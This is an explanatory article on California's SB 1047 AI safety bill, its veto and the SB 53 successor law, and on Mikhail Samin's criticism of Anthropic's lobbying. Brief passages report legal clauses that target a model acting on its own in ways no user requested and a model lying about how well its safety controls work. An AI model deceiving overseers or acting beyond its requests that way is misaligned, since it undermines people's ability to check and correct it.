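# Mikhail Samin's campaigning for California's SB 1047

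## What was SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan for and test against catastrophic harm. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Mikhail Samin, a former activist in Russia who runs two small AI safety nonprofits, supported the bill and persistently criticized how AI companies, above all Anthropic, dealt with it. Much of that dispute is about particular clauses, several of which changed over the summer of 2024.

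### Whom the bill covered

The bill applied only to very large models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

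Probably no model qualified in mid-2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analysed the bill for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. The committee also saw a weakness in the $100 million floor. If computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than that to train, and only a new law could extend the rules to it.

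The developer's duties all referred to "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
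- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the bill would still cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon, even though each paper was public.

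### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan for preventing critical harm, before training began. The plan had to describe the tests the developer would use to judge the risk, including the risk that someone would later modify the model. It also had to set out the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer had to follow the plan, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the plan every year and publish it. The developer could redact the published version to protect trade secrets, public safety or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

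Before training, developers also needed cybersecurity good enough for the risks, including attacks by well-funded and sophisticated groups. They also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under their control. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The strongest clause barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

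The bill required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents included theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies could not stop employees or contractors from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, and had to offer an anonymous internal channel. This protection covered even warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough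 computing power to train a covered model.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, that would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. Auditors and cluster operators would have faced much smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation.

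### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Senate's version let developers exempt a model from most of the rules by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An Assembly committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed the exemption in June. It also made outside audits mandatory, then set to begin in 2028.

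The August amendments went further, and mostly in the developers' direction. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, tied them to that company by name. As Calvin set them out, they did the following:

- They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
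- They removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, so that the bill created no new criminal liability.
- They replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law.
- They added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could change.
- They limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

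The last of these greatly reduced pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state's power to act against unsafe practice before a catastrophe has happened or is imminent. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, though California courts, as Calvin noted, grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Other changes made the bill stricter. The August amendments required developers to publish their SSPs, which the earlier text had sent only to the regulator, and the final text brought the audits forward from 2028 to 2026. Under the "reasonable care" standard, a company that fell behind its rivals on safety would have had a weaker defence, because a court could consider whether its SSP was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models.

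The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. These totals are from the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Press releases and news reports from that week give different totals. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

### The two camps

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, backed it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (2024), a press release from Wiener's office, quoted Hinton asking for "legislation with real teeth". The committee's list of supporters in June included the state council of the service workers' union SEIU and several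 AI safety research groups. Actors and AI company employees later supported the bill too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered an official position of "support if amended".

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents of the bill, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Democratic members of Congress and most of the state's business lobby also opposed it.

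The opponents' strongest argument concerned open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would be held responsible for uses they could neither foresee nor block, and so would stop publishing. The June amendments addressed the shutdown part of this concern by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls. Liability was harder to resolve, and the committee's own figures supported the critics. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for copies that other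 people had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The final text reduced the problem but did not remove it. It required that the model had materially enabled the harm, and it held the developer to reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

Opponents also argued, more loosely, that the bill would harm innovation. The Chamber of Commerce said that its duties were vague, that compliance would be expensive, and that it regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, predicted that the rules would entrench the largest developers. The committee answered that the requirements were "not onerous" and applied only to models costing over $100 million, and that the companies already claimed to do most of what the bill asked. Very few small firms train models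 on that scale, so the bill would have imposed little direct cost on them. The committee's answer was weaker on indirect costs, since many startups build on models that larger companies give away and would lose out if those companies stopped.

Opponents also argued for leaving regulation to the federal government. The Chamber of Commerce warned of inconsistencies with federal regulation, and some opponents said a state should not regulate risks to national security. Supporters replied that the federal government had not done enough, LAist reported. Wiener said the bill put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and foreign leaders. The bill also required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies, and it did not apply where federal law pre-empted it.

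### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill but rejected some of its opponents' arguments. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and those who thought California had no role in addressing national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

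Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether a system operates in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, which would leave the public with "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

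One of Newsom's two complaints calls for a wider bill and the other for a narrower one. They are compatible only if the law regulates uses, which works better for some dangers than for others. A rule about high-risk settings suits software that screens job applicants or advises doctors. It is much less clear how the rule would apply to someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen, because nobody has deployed the chatbot in a high-risk setting. Developers know roughly how much computing power they are about to buy, so with a size threshold they know before training whether the rules apply, though size is a crude measure of danger. Newsom's warning about small models was fair, but his veto message gave no example of a dangerous one.

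Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback. The bill's sponsors already had an answer to the demand that rules keep pace with the technology, because the Government Operations Agency was to revise the computing thresholds every year based on the scientific literature. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the veto message line by line and objected to its portrayal of the bill as heavy regulation. He wrote that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This describes the safety and security protocol fairly but omits the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and repeated that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

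### What became law instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) also cited 17 other AI bills he had signed within a month, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarking. The experts' working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. It also found that evidence of weapons risks and of concerns about loss of control had grown since the March draft.

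Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on that report, and this time Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026. According to *What They Are Saying* (2025), a press release Wiener's office issued before the signing, large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The bill legally protects employees who reveal critical risks or violations, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. SB 53 is more specific than SB 1047 in requiring developers to report when they catch a model lying about how well its safety controls work, if the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

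SB 53 is narrower in most other respects. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, where SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. It also leaves out SB 1047's requirements for yearly outside audits, a shutdown capability and identity checks on customers of computing clusters, as well as its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that publishes its protocol, follows it and reports its incidents has met the main duties of SB 53 even if the model it releases turns out to be dangerous, whereas the release itself could have broken the law under SB 1047.

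## What did Samin do and argue in support of the bill?

Samin's support for the bill followed from his fear that AI will kill everyone on the planet. On his personal website, he puts the chance of this at 70 to 85 percent. He shows no calculation, so the figure is a personal judgement. He concludes that governments must be able to make sure nobody builds superhuman AI before people know how to do so safely. On his profile at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, he calls "a capacity for global regulation" necessary.

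SB 1047 fell far short of that. It would have been the law of one state, it would have let developers build models of any capability if they took reasonable care, and its definition of critical harm included events far less severe than extinction. But Samin's AI Safety and Governance Fund published a general argument for modest measures in August 2024. It said that some steps cost little and make sense even before a government accepts that AI could kill everyone, because they help officials understand the problem and deal with it directly later. SB 1047 fits that description. It would have given the Attorney General access to safety plans, incident reports and warnings from employees, and it would have required every developer of a covered model to have a way to shut it down. A government that later wanted to halt a dangerous project would need all of these. The argument depends on a first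 law making a second one easier, but legislators might instead decide that they had already dealt with AI.

### The record from 2024

Samin came to AI policy from Russian opposition politics. He co-founded the Moscow branch of Vesna, a democratic movement, coordinated election observers and wrote legal appeals that won cases against the government. He also founded AudD, a music recognition company, which allowed him to donate more than $100,000 to nonprofits. He now runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute (AIGSI) alongside the fund. According to AIGSI's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, neither organization pays salaries, and all their funding goes to communications, such as advertising and a chatbot that argues AI threatens human survival.

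Few public records from 2024 connect Samin to SB 1047. The clearest is a comment he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum late that year, after the veto, advising people on where to donate. He called the bill "the closest we got to a very good thing" and thought it had been "a coin toss" whether Newsom would sign it. He took this as evidence that the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, was competent, and said he had given the Center $1,000 that year. His forum posts from 2024 were about other subjects, including the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX and a chatbot's claims to be conscious.

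No public record has come to light of Samin lobbying for the bill, organising for it or reacting to the veto at the time. The bill's sponsors ran a public campaign in September. In *How to help crucial AI safety legislation pass with 10 minutes of effort* (2024), a staff member of the Action Fund asked forum readers to email Newsom a short letter in their own words and to help five friends or relatives do the same. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* (2024) reported over 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month and over 7,000 signatures on a petition.

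In August 2024, Samin's AI Safety and Governance Fund set out to test which explanations of extinction risk work on which audiences, mainly through Reddit advertisements. Its published plan did not mention SB 1047. One message contrasted ordinary programs, which people write as instructions, with modern AI systems, which consist of trillions of numbers that nobody designed or understands. By an early progress report, the fund had raised about $23,000, less than half of the minimum it thought it needed, and had spent little of it. It paid about $0.10 per click, so $23,000 would have bought roughly 230,000 clicks. Between 3 and 5 percent of the people who saw an advertisement clicked on it, compared with a Reddit benchmark of 0.2 to 0.6 percent, according to AIGSI. The fund acknowledged that it did not know how much readers changed their minds in the long run.

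### What Anthropic asked for

Samin published his fullest defence of the bill in November 2025, more than a year after the veto, in a long critique of Anthropic. Much of it responds to a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, under the heading "Support If Amended". The company did not support the bill as it stood, and promised its support only if the legislature made every change it listed.

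Anthropic agreed with the bill's central aim. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not think companies had adequate incentives to prevent such harm. It mainly proposed relying on liability after a catastrophe and dropping most rules about what companies must do beforehand. Any company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not decide what went into it. If defects in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

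Anthropic wrote that courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent such misuse. An AI developer, however, can train its system to refuse, so Anthropic accepted that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

The letter also contained many smaller requests. Anthropic wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, no mention of perjury, and an exemption for military and intelligence operations that served US national security. It wanted courts to order a developer to secure a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them. It also asked the legislature to remove identity checks on customers of computing clusters.

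### Enforcement before harm

Samin defended enforcement before harm occurs by comparing it to laws against reckless driving, which apply even when the driver has hit nobody. He saw no reason to treat reckless AI developers more leniently. He found Anthropic's position especially hard to accept because the company had said in 2023 that it should act as though AI might be very hard to make safe.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew what good practice was in AI safety, which it called "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Its own responsible scaling policy (RSP), the first in the industry, was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product. A state that fixed standards this early might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

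This is a good reply to the analogy, because courts can punish reckless driving when people broadly agree on what careful driving looks like, and in 2024 there was much less agreement on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic's plan relied on the same knowledge, since after a catastrophe a court would have had to decide whether the company's SSP fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". If a court can do that afterwards, it can probably recognise gross negligence beforehand. Anthropic also wrote that its RSP had proved effective and a reasonable burden over two major product launches, which suggests that people in the field already knew of something worth requiring.

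A better argument for Samin's side than the one about driving is that a developer may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. A commenter under *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), a LessWrong post that went through the letter point by point, imagined a developer worth $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion in damage, the developer can pay, so the threat of liability should make it careful. If the damage is $400 billion, it can pay only a small fraction, and the threat is far too weak for the risk. The commenter pointed to nuclear power plants, which pay penalties for unsafe practices even if no accident follows. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would help only if insurers could price the risk accurately and stayed solvent after the first claims. For anyone who shares Samin's estimate of the danger, liability fails completely in the worst case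 because nobody would be alive to sue.

Samin's description of Anthropic's letter was less accurate than his argument against it. He wrote that Anthropic opposed all pre-harm enforcement, even audits of whether companies followed their own SSPs. Anthropic proposed keeping pre-harm enforcement if a company failed to develop, publish or implement an SSP, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. It did not ask the legislature to remove the yearly outside audit, but it did want to end the state's power to sue over an inadequate SSP. The LessWrong post described this power as the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes, but called it "extremely unclear" how often it would have worked.

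### Mandatory safety plans

Samin also wrote that Anthropic opposed a requirement to develop SSPs, but in the letter Anthropic wanted large developers to "be required to establish and publish an SSP". He treated Anthropic's praise for mandatory SSPs in its August letter to Newsom (2024) as an admission, although the company had already accepted the idea in July.

The passages he quoted were objections to the standards an SSP would have to meet. The July text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required an SSP to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The SSP also had to name the tests and results that would justify this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing.

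So the disagreement was over whether a weak plan should satisfy the law. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer could have complied by publishing a page that promised almost nothing. The public could have criticised the plan, and a court could have held it against the company after a catastrophe, but before then the state could have sought a remedy only if the danger was imminent. Samin thought it plainly good to require companies to take reasonable steps against catastrophe. He had the better argument on this, because the July text explicitly did not require certainty, and a duty to publish a plan achieves little if the plan can be empty.

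Anthropic was more convincing about the details. Training can take months, and before it starts a developer cannot comprehensively describe every later test. The LessWrong post expressed little sympathy for this objection, and doubt that a company could reliably carry out a procedure if writing it down precisely took a lot of extra work. The final bill sensibly stopped requiring the SSP itself to include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and asked for that detail in the records of the tests the developer actually ran.

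### A state agency

The July version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance, review companies' yearly certifications and update the definition of a covered model. Anthropic wanted the Division removed from the bill. The company argued that the agencies enforcing the bill had a "broad yet vague" mandate and no firsthand experience building frontier models. It also argued that the Division might harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies.

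Samin called the worry about startups ridiculous because the rules would apply only to frontier companies. That was broadly true of the final bill but less so of the version Anthropic criticised. Under the July text, the Division could have decided from 2027 how much fine-tuning of a covered model made a company the developer of a new one, with no minimum cost. A small company that adapted a large open model could in principle have come under the full rules. Anthropic asked for a minimum of $10 million, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if that was higher. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which largely removed the problem.

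On expertise, Samin pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that employs people with experience of frontier models. The example shows that a government can hire such people. It is weaker evidence that they would write good rules, because in 2024 the institute tested models and had no power to regulate the companies that made them.

Abolishing the Division would not have removed the need for expertise either, because under Anthropic's plan a court would have had to judge whether an SSP was good enough. According to the LessWrong post, courts were less likely than an agency to fall under the industry's influence, but almost certain to lack specialists. A commenter there added that if AI that matches human abilities is two or three years away, and a competent agency takes as long to build, a government that waits for best practices to emerge will start too late. This is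 a serious problem for Anthropic's argument, since the company itself expected dangerous capabilities soon.

### Whistleblowers

Samin wrote that Anthropic wanted to remove the bill's whistleblower protections. The company asked the legislature to narrow them. Its proposal would have protected employees who reported false statements about a safety and security protocol or a failure to follow one. It would have excluded contractors and subcontractors, who Anthropic thought might include even food vendors. Anthropic feared that broader wording would encourage people to leak intellectual property or disrupt companies over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk. It said it did not intend to limit the protections already in California's Labor Code.

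The narrower version would still have lost an important protection in the July text, which covered employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Under Anthropic's proposal, each company would have written its own SSP, so the new protection would not have covered an employee who thought the plan itself was too weak. Current and former OpenAI employees had raised a related concern in June 2024, when they published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. The California Assembly committee quoted the letter at length in its analysis of the bill, including the complaint that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

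The case for covering contractors was less clear. The LessWrong post otherwise favoured broad protections, but it said that covering contractors imposed substantial costs for little obvious benefit, even though some of them might see evidence of danger.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends just over $100 million on the computing power to train a model. In its SSP, the developer promises to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It is in a hurry, so it skips the tests and releases the model, and nothing goes wrong.

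Under the July text, the company has broken the law, because it had to ensure that its staff implemented the SSP "as written". The Attorney General can immediately sue for a civil penalty. At the final bill's rates, as summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, the company would owe up to about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. A senior officer who had knowingly certified compliance could also be prosecuted for perjury.

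Anthropic's letter can be read in two ways. Under its detailed list of changes, the state could act against a company that fails to "implement" its SSP, which covers this case. Anthropic proposed no new penalty rates, so the maximum would again be about $10 million. But the letter's summary of the same proposal limits enforcement to making sure that companies publish their SSPs and do not misrepresent whether they follow them. On that reading, the company would owe nothing unless it had misled somebody about the tests. On either reading, it would owe nothing if it had never promised any tests.

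Under the final bill, the penalty for not running the tests is zero. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) noted that the amendments allowed civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General would struggle to prove an imminent threat, partly because the company never ran the tests that might have revealed one. The state could still ask a court to order the testing, and from 2026 an outside auditor should have noticed the omission. The $10 million penalty could apply only if the model later caused harm or came close to it.

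In this case, the final bill was weaker than Anthropic's list of changes, which counts against Samin's claim that the company wanted to let developers be as irresponsible as they liked until something went wrong. SB 53 is also stricter than the final bill here, since it requires large developers to implement the safety frameworks they publish, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). But its civil penalties are small. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, about one percent of what this developer spent on computing power.

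### The lesson Samin drew

Samin's closest recorded response to the veto is his remark about a coin toss, in which he treated the defeat as a near miss by competent people who deserved more money. By November 2025 he was more interested in who had opposed the bill and why. Anthropic had written in July 2024 that provisions outside the bill's "safety core" had largely caused the broad opposition. Samin thought most of the opposition came from a campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and others, and that most of these opponents would have fought any bill.

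SB 53, a narrower bill, later became law, which gives Anthropic's explanation some support. But SB 53 left out much of what opponents of SB 1047 had disliked, so its passage does not show that Samin was wrong about them. Samin concluded that Anthropic's employees should not rely on the company to support strong regulation and should pressure its leaders. His nonprofits now focus on politicians and the public. AIGSI says the AI industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to fight regulation. It hopes to win over enough officials and voters that this kind of interference would hurt the industry.

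## Did Anthropic support the bill or work against it?

On 28 November 2025, Samin wrote that Anthropic had worked against SB 1047. He claimed that the company lobbied hard to weaken the bill, then tried to kill it, and behaved better than other AI companies only because its own staff objected. Readers can check the first claim against the two letters Anthropic sent in 2024. The other two depend largely on people Samin did not name, which he said was to protect them. Readers cannot check his statements that he had seen supporting documents in some cases and had left out some claims he could not confirm with several independent people.

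Samin conceded that the other companies in the race did much worse and were more dishonest. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI said it created legal uncertainty, according to a news report carried by ThePrint. Samin thought Anthropic's need to look good to its own employees fully explained the difference. This claim is hard to test, because it would explain almost anything helpful the company did.

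### The "patchwork" argument

According to Samin, Anthropic's leaders at first told employees that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible and that the company should push only for federal legislation. That position would have ruled out endorsing SB 1047 in any form. Samin wrote that after staff pushed back, the company softened its opposition and sent the Support If Amended letter.

This account rests on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's public statements make the first part plausible. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it still said it would rather have federal rules than "a patchwork of state regulations". In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, though, Anthropic argued nearly the opposite. It feared that Congress would not act in time, and suggested that California could draw on federal expertise in national security. By then, the leaders had either changed their minds or stopped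 making the argument in public.

There is also some evidence that employees were keener on the bill than the company was. In 2025, Samin complained in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, that Anthropic "for the most part, didn't even support SB-1047". An Anthropic employee replied that they and many colleagues had supported it. The employee favoured a law requiring companies to have something like a responsible scaling policy, but thought that writing the ideas of 2023 into detailed rules would have been a serious mistake. This does not show that staff pressure produced the July letter.

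### Amendments and committees

Samin's main public evidence that Anthropic tried to kill the bill is his claim that the company proposed amendments touching the subject of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill.

A California bill goes through committees that each handle particular subjects before the full house votes on it. If late amendments raise a new subject, the bill may have to go back to the committee responsible. The bill can be voted down at each extra hearing, or a hostile chair can hold it until the session ends. The 2024 session ended on 31 August, less than six weeks after Anthropic's July letter. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic's approach "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook".

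An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill as written "could blunt America's competitive edge in AI development". The company wanted to refocus it on frontier model safety and drop approaches that could not adapt to a fast-moving technology. The spokesperson defended the substance of the amendments but did not answer Tegmark's point about procedure.

The July letter covers liability, labour law, cloud computing, state agencies and military use, but the bill already dealt with most of those subjects, and most of the letter's main requests were to delete or narrow something in the bill. Anthropic also discussed what would happen if "the final committee" accepted only some of its changes, which suggests it expected Assembly Appropriations, where it sent the letter, to be the last committee to consider the bill. The committee adopted many of the changes, and the full Assembly passed the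 bill about two weeks later. Someone who wanted either to kill the bill or to narrow it might have written the same letter, so the amendments alone are not enough to support Samin's charge. Any other evidence he had came from his private sources.

### The customer-identification rule

Samin wrote that Anthropic lobbied very hard against the rule requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers. He said the rule was nearly irrelevant to Anthropic's own work, and that the company opposed it because it affected Amazon, a major investor that also sells cloud computing.

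In July, Anthropic gave different reasons, saying that the rule duplicated federal requirements and was unrelated to how developers keep their models safe. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving the rule out, but they don't do much to justify opposing the bill over it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #78*, a weekly review of AI news from August 2024, thought the rule was worth keeping. He could see why Anthropic might disagree, but found it hard to understand how the company could treat the rule as a dealbreaker.

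It is public knowledge that Anthropic asked for the deletion, and that Amazon had invested in the company and had an interest in the rule. Samin claims that Anthropic made the request because of Amazon, but the sources for this are private. He took the episode as proof that Anthropic would give in to investors. In a message about raising money, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written that Anthropic should "hold firm" if investors asked for concessions. A commenter pointed out that Amodei was discussing Gulf states, not Amazon, and Samin reworded the passage.

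The legislature kept the rule. In its August letter to the governor, Anthropic listed the rule under "miscellaneous other issues" and said the burdens were likely to be manageable if the state was sensible about them. The company was not fighting hard for Amazon in that letter, though it may still have been doing so elsewhere.

### How many of its requests did Anthropic get?

Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Samin called this misleading. By his count the legislature fully granted five of the company's requests, partly granted three, and refused only one, the request for more time to report safety incidents.

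Samin's count covers only the nine minor requests in Anthropic's letter, not the six main ones. Mowshowitz had gone through both lists in August 2024. He found five of the minor requests granted, three partly granted and one refused, which matches Samin's count. Of the main requests, he found three granted, two mostly granted and one refused. In total, Anthropic had eight of its 15 requests granted, five partly or mostly granted, and two refused. Samin's count therefore leaves out the most important request that the legislature refused, which was to delete the customer-identification rule. This omission is odd because Samin says Anthropic fought hard for that deletion.

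Mowshowitz was also sometimes generous in judging whether Anthropic's requests had been met. He counted its request to narrow the whistleblower protections as granted, though "not an exact match". But a late text of *SB 1047* still had both whistleblower clauses that Anthropic wanted removed, on unreasonable risk and on contractors, so the company had grounds for telling Newsom that this complaint remained. It had also asked to remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms", which stayed in the final bill.

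Even so, Anthropic won more than "halfway" suggests. Its central demand was for much less enforcement before harm occurs. In mid-August, Wiener told The Nation (2024) that his team liked the "bulk" of the company's proposals but that he was reluctant to embrace this one fully. The August amendments then gave the company most of what it wanted on this point. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener as saying he believed the bill now addressed Anthropic's "core concerns".

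Samin complained that Anthropic still did not formally support the bill. Anthropic had not broken a promise, because it had written in its July letter that it "may or may not" support the bill if only some of the changes were made. But a company that wanted the bill to pass could hardly have expected a better result, as Mowshowitz argued before he had seen Anthropic's answer. He explained that the legislature had kept the 72-hour deadline because it matched an existing rule for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and that it was unrealistic to hope for more when so many people could block a bill at that stage. He called on Anthropic to support the bill publicly and said he would trust the company less if it stayed neutral.

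### The letter to the governor

In its August letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It praised the bill for requiring developers to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, tying their liability to the plan's quality, and encouraging them to invest in safety research. It still worried about state influence over audits and about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions, which it called "a vector for overreach".

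The letter's subject line was "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)". Samin wrote that a letter in favour of a bill in Sacramento is supposed to state its position in the subject line, with a word such as "support" or a request for the governor's signature, and that staff would otherwise not file it among the letters in support. He cited several California lobbying guides that give this advice. Anthropic evidently knew the convention, because its July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in the subject line. Samin thought the omission let the company tell Amazon that it had not supported the bill while telling its employees and the AI safety community that it had.

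How the governor's staff filed the letter is not publicly known. They were unlikely to leave a letter from the head of a leading AI company unread because of its heading, although they may have left it out of a tally of supporters. The body of the letter supports Samin's case better than the subject line does. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He listed pros and cons to help the governor decide, and discussed what California should do "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted".

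Most people who followed the bill took Anthropic's letter as help, although it was a favourable assessment and not an endorsement. The bill's sponsors cited it in their favour. The trade press called it "cautious support", as in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). After the veto, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had backed the bill, counted Anthropic as an eventual supporter in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*. Samin granted that the letter did more good than silence would have done. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were the two leading developers that could accept the bill, which made it harder for opponents to say that it would ruin the industry.

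Samin tried to settle how favourable the letter was by offering a bet to Anthropic researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds or anyone else at the company. Someone would show the letter to random people in San Francisco. Samin bet that more than half of the first 20 who read at least a page would say it presented the bill as closer to 51 percent good than to 95 percent good. These terms favoured Samin. The midpoint between the two figures is 73 percent, so he could have won even if every reader thought the letter presented the bill as 70 percent good.

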